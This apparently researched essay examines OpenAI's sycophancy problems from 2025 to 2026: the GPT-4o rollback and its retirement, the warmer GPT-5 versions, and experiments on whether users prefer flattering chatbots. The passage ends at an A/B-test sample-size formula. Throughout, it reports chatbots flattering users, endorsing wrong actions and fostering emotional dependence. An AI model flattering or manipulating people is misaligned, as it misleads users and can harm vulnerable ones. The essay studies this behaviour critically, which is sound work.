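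Lambert also raises the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. Such a failure would barely affect the score on a test that averaged over coding help, homework and recipes. OpenAI's second postmortem gives this idea some support. The company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

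OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend after the launch, but it has not published how ratings or return visits changed once everyone had HH. They may have fallen, or they may have stayed high while the company's reputation suffered. If they stayed high, OpenAI gave up a gain in usage to remove HH, which would make the rollback more impressive than it looks.

### What OpenAI promised

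The two postmortems contain a long list of commitments. The main ones were to:

- treat problems of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as launch-blocking, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the review before each launch;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase first;
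- favor long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions when using feedback in training;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- offer users a choice of default personalities.

The promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence addresses the April decision most directly, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because a tester's unease may be recorded only in a few Slack messages and not in a test score. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. But automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags", so managers did not have to decide whether to trust a colleague's impression over good metrics.

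Georgetown Law's brief noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. The brief also asked who had authorized the April release, which neither postmortem answers. State investigators may eventually find out. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and details about ChatGPT's sycophancy.

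## The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a model that flattered people less. Users protested, and within days OpenAI let subscribers choose GPT-4o again. Over the next four months OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to slower models. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when few people still used it.

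### A less agreeable default

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published on August 7, announced that the new model would be the default for all signed-in users, replacing GPT-4o and four other models. By then OpenAI had the tests for sycophancy that it had lacked in April. It had also trained GPT-5 not to agree too readily, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. On prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

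OpenAI conceded in the announcement that "reducing sycophancy can come with reductions in user satisfaction", but said people would still have good conversations because GPT-5 had made other measurable gains. It did not say whether satisfaction had fallen this time, or by how much.

Because OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke flattery, the two percentages don't show how often ChatGPT flattered people in everyday use. A model can also flatter less and still serve a vulnerable person badly. The Star's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025), an opinion piece, cited an early study by researchers at Hugging Face, an AI company. They found that GPT-5 did less than the old version to encourage people to talk to friends, family or professionals.

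Later comparisons favored GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested it against GPT-4o in October. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises significantly better, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

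### The protest and the return

Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of loss. Some people had built their work around a particular model and found their routines broken. Others felt they had lost a companion. One post, with 10,000 upvotes, said that GPT-4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". OpenAI had not warned users about the change and at first gave them no way to switch back.

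Altman promised to restore GPT-4o within days of GPT-5's launch. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, puts the promise just over 24 hours after the launch, while Platformer dates it to that Sunday, three days after. Either way, OpenAI had no time for a long test of how GPT-5 affected usage. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they depended on had been a mistake.

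Only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It did not cite a fall in any metric. In April, OpenAI's most vocal users had wanted a sycophantic update withdrawn. Many in the vocal group that wanted a sycophantic model back in August may have been other people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

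Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, asked evaluators to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with 9% ties. Such a small gap suggests that the typical person had no strong preference, which is consistent with a minority feeling the loss of GPT-4o deeply.

Restoring GPT-4o reversed only part of the reduction in sycophancy, because most people stayed on GPT-5. But the people who went back to GPT-4o included those most attached to it, who may also have been the most exposed to its faults. OpenAI also had reason to worry about cutting them off, since suddenly losing a companion can be harmful. Platformer recommended that companies give at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

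Replika, an app for making AI companions, had already faced a similar dispute. Around 2020, when it still used OpenAI's technology, it began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic chat, and many users grieved over companions that now seemed cold. The next month Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version, but not newer users, whereas OpenAI's compromise separated paying users from free ones.

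### A warmer GPT-5

On August 15, eight days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes OpenAI's post, in which the company promised small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start" and said they were "not flattery". OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality, but Tangermann's headline called the update more sycophantic.

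If ChatGPT writes "Good question" to everyone, and not just to people who ask good ones, the phrase is flattery rather than ordinary politeness. OpenAI's claim about its tests is plausible, because a warm reply can still include the warning that a business plan won't work. But the post gave no figures, and the tests covered only sycophancy.

OpenAI was not yet testing for emotional dependence. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the August 15 version with an update of October 3, for which the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The comparison included two new tests. One checked whether answers encouraged an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and the other checked how the model responded to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. These are the shares of answers that kept to OpenAI's policies:

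| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the August version. Staff could therefore truthfully report that sycophancy had not risen and still not know whether the friendlier model encouraged dependence.

The addendum has no scores for the version just before the warmth update, so the low scores don't show that the update caused the problem. OpenAI also built the tests around difficult cases that its models were handling badly, so a low starting score was likely. Failures in everyday conversations would have been much rarer.

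### Code Orange

In mid-October, Altman posted that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could behave more like a friend again for people who wanted that. He also said adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

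This is the closest thing on record to an OpenAI executive weighing the safer model against usage, but the sentence about connecting with users is the reporters' paraphrase. The paraphrase doesn't make clear whether Turley blamed the safety changes or only meant the model that had them. GPT-5 had other drawbacks, including its formal tone and the fact that users could no longer choose between models.

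OpenAI also had a broader problem with demand. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati reported in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that some staff had noticed a worrying change over the previous year in how people responded to improvements. One employee said that in earlier years usage had surged after every big upgrade. If OpenAI could no longer count on smarter models to attract users, it would have worried about ChatGPT's appeal even without any change to the chatbot's sycophancy.

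The Times reported only one of the memo's goals, so others may have set limits on harm. By then, OpenAI had estimated from a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

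In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and described its most used version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as "warmer by default". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that OpenAI also added five personalities (Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky) to the four users could choose from in August (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd).

A menu lets people who want a warm chatbot have one without imposing it on everybody else, but OpenAI had made the default warmer too. Few Instagram users changed their settings, and if ChatGPT's users are similar, the default matters more than the menu. OpenAI disclosed in its safety report that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on offline mental health tests than the October 3 model, though still better than the August 15 one. OpenAI knew about the decline when it released the model, though warmth was not the only thing that had changed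 and may not have caused it.

### Code red and user signals

On December 1 Altman declared a "code red", one step above orange on OpenAI's scale for urgent product work. This was two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company had declared code reds before, to focus employees on a single goal. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to personalize better, and to answer a wider range of questions, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*.

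In the memo, Altman also told employees to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025). He wanted side projects such as the video generator Sora to pause for eight weeks. He also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of "things like LM arena", a leaderboard based on users' votes, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*.

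User signals include one-click ratings and choices between two answers. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes further passages of the Journal story about how OpenAI had used these signals. ChatGPT asked people to choose between answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the results. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on tests of science or reasoning, but the finished model did so well with users that engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

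Those warnings were about the training method rather than the behavior of any one version. The rise in daily active users was large. A person who had worked on the model described it to Schechner and colleagues as "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a ‘wow’ bump". Nobody has published the figure.

According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from it. This was more reasonable in December than it would have been in April, because the company now had tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and responses to mental illness. User signals can also reveal wrong or slow answers. Tangermann wrote that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that meant more sycophancy, but he quotes no such statement from the memo. Training on what users like could still encourage a harmful habit that none of the tests detect,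 as happened with emotional reliance before October.

Competition did not ease afterward. ChatGPT missed a target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The model router

GPT-5 came with a router, software that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply, which helps with mathematics or planning but can take minutes. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when people switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct.

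In September 2025 OpenAI began testing the router as a safety measure. Responding to "strong reactions" over GPT-4o, Turley said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025) that the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 "designed to handle these contexts with extra care" when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It chose a model for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Users who had pushed for GPT-4o's return could now get replies from a different model when they were upset.

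In December OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its $5 plan. The Decoder, summarizing a report by WIRED, wrote that they would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected a reasoning model. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models were slow. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

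OpenAI had thus removed a feature with a safety function after daily use fell, but the evidence suggests people disliked waiting for answers rather than the safety function. Shortly after GPT-5's launch, Altman said the router had increased the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI estimated that signs of distress were rare, so few of those additional users can have been in distress.

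OpenAI had also stopped routing sensitive messages to reasoning models two months earlier. In its notes for October 3, it wrote that the updated GPT-5 Instant handled these messages just as well as the reasoning model, so the router would send them to Instant, which was quicker. After that change, a person who told ChatGPT about a crisis would not have waited minutes for a reply.

Users continued to favor speed when safety was not involved. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, spent on an answer at the standard setting, because it had observed that people preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February. Cost is another explanation for removing the router, since reasoning models are more expensive to run and OpenAI was losing a lot of money.

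OpenAI answered the concern about safety by pointing to GPT-5.2 Instant's test scores. Its safety report, from OpenAI, gives the share of answers that were not unsafe:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3% | 68.4% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 96.3% |

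The scores mostly support OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Instant did better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning model, on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance. The gap on self-harm deserves more attention, because Instant gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time and Thinking 3.7%. But reasoning models were not reliably safer, since the previous generation's had done much worse than its fast counterpart on two of the three tests.

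These are OpenAI's own tests, and they use conversations close to the worst case. They can't show what happened to people in distress after OpenAI removed the router. Still, this is a weak case of lock-in, because OpenAI had largely moved the protection into the fast model before the removal. The original design was dangerous because it tied a safeguard to a feature that people disliked for unrelated reasons. If the October update had failed, OpenAI would have had to choose between losing daily users and leaving free users with less protection.

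### The retirement of GPT-4o

At a livestreamed question session in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman called it "a model that some users really love" and said it was also harming some users. He promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Developers could still use it in their own products.

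OpenAI explained publicly that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because most of the users counted could not have chosen the model. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, it was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

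If everyone who used GPT-4o on a given day had left ChatGPT in protest, OpenAI's main metric, daily active users, would have fallen by about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the increase Turley had asked for in October.

People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason. Officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this, but the two explanations are compatible. In August 2025, OpenAI restored the model even though it already knew of people who had become delusional while using ChatGPT. Six months later, the harm was still a reason to remove GPT-4o, but removing it had become much easier, which may explain why OpenAI acted then. Lawyers suing OpenAI credited their lawsuits with pushing the company to act.

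Many of the remaining users believed GPT-4o had helped them in ways other models could not. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April, then helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He called getting rid of it "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona, Jayce, had made her more confident, and she feared the emotional harm of removing it could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Some compared the concern about mental health to earlier panics over violent video games.

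The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said most involved GPT-4o. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, thought the retirement was overdue. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor on OpenAI's well-being council, said the model had kept many people "glued to it".

Neither the testimonies nor the cases show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed people. It was the model most people got for much of the period after its release in May 2024, so it would probably appear in most of the 300 cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. People who credit it with saving their lives can't know whether a less flattering model would have done the same. The users' strongest argument is that, whatever OpenAI should have built in the first place, people had come to depend on GPT-4o, and removing it abruptly carried its own risk.

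The Journal attributed both the model's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to build emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people. If that is right, OpenAI could not have removed the danger without also removing some of what Estrella and Lampret valued. OpenAI consulted its well-being council about supporting people attached to its models and published a help document acknowledging that the change could feel frustrating. It gave 15 days' notice, which was better than the lack of notice in August but much less than the several months Platformer had recommended. By June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said that models would generally stay available for 90 days after a successor came out.

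### Warmth in later models

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone through 2026, not always in the same direction. On January 22 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. On February 10, three days before GPT-4o's retirement, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". Users could still set the amount of warmth, enthusiasm and emoji themselves.

In March OpenAI updated the next default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to use fewer caveats. Two weeks later it reduced the model's "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Such teasers invite another message, so reducing them could have lowered the number of messages people sent. OpenAI didn't publish the update's effect on usage, but the update is a small counterexample to the idea that it kept every behavior that prolonged conversations.

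A June update to GPT-5.5 Instant is harder to judge. OpenAI said that the model would adjust better when people disagreed with it, where it might previously have repeated itself. That is an improvement when the person has pointed out a mistake, but it could move the model back toward sycophancy if the model can't distinguish valid objections from mistaken ones.

OpenAI made its written rules on companionship stricter during the same period. In October 2025, the month of Code Orange, it added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. In December, it set out separate principles for users under 18. On August 18, 2026, it clarified how its models should handle relational conversations with teenagers and what they should do when a user's question is based on a false or unsupported premise.

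## Do users prefer the behavior that staff want removed?

The lock-in explanation depends on users liking the behavior staff have flagged, or at least missing it if it were removed. Researchers have tested this for sycophancy by giving some people a more agreeable chatbot than they gave others. People usually rate a chatbot lower when it challenges them, but making an ordinary chatbot even more agreeable seems to raise its ratings little, if at all.

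The results also depend on when researchers ask. People can say what they want from a chatbot in general (stated preference), rate an answer or a conversation right afterward (immediate preference), or show what they still value or return to after weeks of use (lasting preference). Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices measure only immediate preference.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

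*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted AI to have. This is a general preference, and they may feel differently when the truth is unflattering to them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal matters, especially conflicts, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time.

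The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined conflicts, people who read the endorsing reply rated its quality 9% to 15% higher and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

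The alternative in the live chats was unusually harsh. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that they told the less sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few safety teams would propose such a harsh replacement. A gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale is rather small for two versions that differ so much. The experiments had no neutral version, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

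Participants frequently described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. People who say they want the truth may therefore see no conflict in preferring such a chatbot.

### Removing sycophancy and adding more

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline was the ordinary model, and the other three were instructed to be objective (putting accuracy ahead of agreement), mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. All four scored between 53% and 54.4% on a test of general knowledge. The researchers then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers, and measured how often each version's final answer was correct. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

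| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective version about half a point less than the baseline. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of these ratings.

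A team that made the baseline more flattering would therefore see no gain in ratings and might conclude that users don't care about sycophancy, but its ratings would fall if it tried to remove the sycophancy already there. A company can stay locked in to its chatbot's current level of sycophancy even when it has no reason to increase it.

With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small gain from extra sycophancy. The researchers measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. People rated the objective version lower but exchanged about as many messages with it as with the baseline, though the study's rules limited how much this could vary.

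In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Those who used the objective version added more words, but their final emails were no better than anyone else's. A manager could reasonably question whether the objective version was worth a drop in satisfaction, at least for simple writing tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger test of adding sycophancy in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Before most of these decisions, they talked either with a chatbot that imitated ChatGPT's usual style or with one told to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The share of the chatbot's arguments that favored the participant's side was 62% in the usual style and 77% in the more sycophantic version.

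People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, a choice the researchers carried out for 1% of participants. All three differences are tiny and the last is statistically weak, but none favors more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the "bliss point", the level of validation users like best.

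If so, a small reduction might cost very little. Suppose approval peaks at the baseline and falls off along a simple curve:

approval lost ≈ *k* × (change in sycophancy)²

Here *k* is a constant. If moving all the way to the objective version lowers satisfaction by 0.64 points, moving half as far would lower it by about 0.16. Neither team tested a partial reduction, so the shape of the curve is a guess. But a company that sees a large loss from a strict fix has good reason to try a milder one, even though that leaves more of the harm in place. Facebook did this with posts that users considered bad for the world.

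HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, doesn't fully fit this pattern, because users preferred it even though GPT-4o was already sycophantic. HH's other changes may have contributed to its appeal. Models in general show little sign of becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found that all favored the user's side, but the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024.

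### Tone, agreement and usefulness

Someone who wants to quit a steady job and sell novelty candles might get a friendly answer that endorses the plan and lists the permits the business needs. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the person liked the tone, the endorsement or the list.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) further divides agreement by whether a chatbot goes along with a user's factual claims, judgments or feelings. It also distinguishes sycophancy from empathy, which involves understanding someone's feelings and point of view. A chatbot could recognize that the would-be candle seller is miserable at work without endorsing the plan.

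Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately in one of their experiments with imagined conflicts. Each of the 804 participants read one reply, either an endorsement or a criticism, written in a neutral style or in the style of a close friend. Agreement raised ratings of quality and the intention to return, but tone had no significant effect on either. Agreement also raised moral trust, meaning belief in the chatbot's integrity, but it did so less when the reply was warm, a difference that was barely significant. Participants seem to have rewarded agreement more than friendliness, though tone may matter more over a long conversation than in a single reply.

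In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone. People rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognizing their strengths (a standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary). They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

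In another of the team's studies, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. The sycophantic one was the chatbot that 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

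This differs from what 228 other people told the researchers beforehand. They said they would value emotional support much more from someone close to them than from a chatbot. The 54.6% majority is also modest, and an average rating would hide that nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that stayed neutral or challenged them.

A chatbot that tends to agree with users can still give them useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot imitating ChatGPT favored people's initial leanings but still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic version did almost nothing to bring decisions closer together. Ordinary chatbots therefore probably deserve some of the approval they receive, and users would be right to rate a chatbot lower if a fix removed useful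 information along with the flattery.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found that people respond differently to different parts of sycophancy. Across two studies, 586 participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. They trusted it more and wanted to use it more when it seemed more excited, and less when it fawned more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with their trust or their desire to use it.

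These are correlations, so something else about the chatbots may explain them. The participants were also reading advice addressed to someone else, and flattery is easier to see through when it isn't about you. That may be why agreement mattered much less to them than to the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### After weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether users' immediate preference for a sycophantic chatbot fades as its agreement becomes predictable. In their three-week trial of 1,364 people, some used no chatbot, and the rest each had 12 conversations with either a sycophantic or a neutral one about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. Both groups felt more understood over time, but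 the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The trial counts against the idea that people soon tire of agreement. The researchers gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone, so the trial is weaker evidence about gushing praise like HH's, which may well become irritating.

Although users preferred the sycophantic version, those who used it were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the chatbot would not measure this. They did not spend significantly less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow or disappear over a year.

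Some users come to dislike flattery once they notice it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Users described detecting flattery by proposing deliberately weak business ideas, pretending to be someone else or asking a rival chatbot the same question. Some stopped trusting ChatGPT's answers, and others rewrote their prompts to get more criticism. But people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought and valued affirmation.

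People who post about flattery aren't typical users, and their posts don't show whether they used ChatGPT less afterward. Someone who writes a prompt to suppress the flattery dislikes it but still counts as a daily active user.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot, and showed some of them a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to return to it, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. A company that relied on such labels might lose a little user approval without preventing much harm.

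### Ratings and return visits in real use

Paid volunteers may not behave like people who use a chatbot by choice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

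Besides sycophancy, the behaviors included writing people's romantic messages word for word, which users may simply have found useful. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a less risky answer. Users can also give a thumbs-up before they see the consequences. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and felt they should have listened to their intuition.

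There is much less evidence on return visits. OpenAI found that people came back more often to HH, but sycophancy wasn't the only thing that had changed in that version. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. In the three-week trial, about 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between versions. However, the researchers paid participants a bonus for finishing.

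To properly measure whether users' preference lasts, a company would have to change only how readily its chatbot agrees with users, then follow ordinary users for months. It could do this by keeping a holdout group on the old version, but no company appears to have published such a test.

### Less agreement without less warmth

Cheng and colleagues' test of tone gives limited support to the idea that people mainly value warmth, which would let a company reduce agreement and keep most of its approval. Writing a critical reply in the style of a close friend did little to raise its ratings. But it did not significantly weaken the reply's effect on people's willingness to repair the relationship, so a company could make replies warmer without losing the benefit of candor.

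The conversations that Rehani and colleagues used are more encouraging. Some came from chatbots instructed to challenge the user's view. Readers rated these chatbots 2.2 to 2.4 out of 5 for fawning, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 for the flattering ones. Excitement ratings were much closer, at 3.5 to 3.6 compared with 3.9 to 4.0. The instructions removed much of the fawning but kept most of the excitement, which was the quality associated with wanting to use the chatbot.

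Training may not easily separate warmth from sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer also made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. OpenAI said sycophancy did not increase when it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, but it published no figures.

A chatbot can also be warm while asking users for effort. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to be more physically active. Participants trusted the empathetic version more, and it tended to do better on step counts and perceived usefulness. The results are tentative because 18 participants did not complete all six weeks.

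In their study of warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer several perspectives on a problem, or ask questions that help users think it through before giving any verdict. The neutral chatbot in the three-week trial offered several perspectives, and people felt less understood by it than by the sycophantic one. But the researchers had also removed validating language from its answers in a second step, so the trial did not test a chatbot that sympathizes with someone's feelings and questions their plan.

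A company could also try to make up the loss with a more capable model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful and asking for it again 5.6 percentage points more often. OpenAI made a similar argument when it launched GPT-5. But greater capability wouldn't end the pressure to flatter, because a more agreeable version of the same model could still get higher ratings in a later test.

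## Why a measured loss of users outweighs a flagged harm

When a company removes a behavior that users like, an A/B test can show the loss of users within days but may never show the reduction in harm. This is partly because a test needs far more users to detect a change in a rare harm than to detect a small fall in the number who come back. Companies also tend to reward staff for results they can measure, and the people who flag harms seldom have authority over launches.

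### How many users a test needs

Two groups of users who get exactly the same product will still behave a little differently by chance, so a team has to decide how much risk of error to accept. At 5% significance, it will wrongly report a difference in one of every 20 tests where the change does nothing. At 80% power, it will detect a real difference of a chosen size four times out of five. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions, such as the share of each group that returns the next day:

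*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

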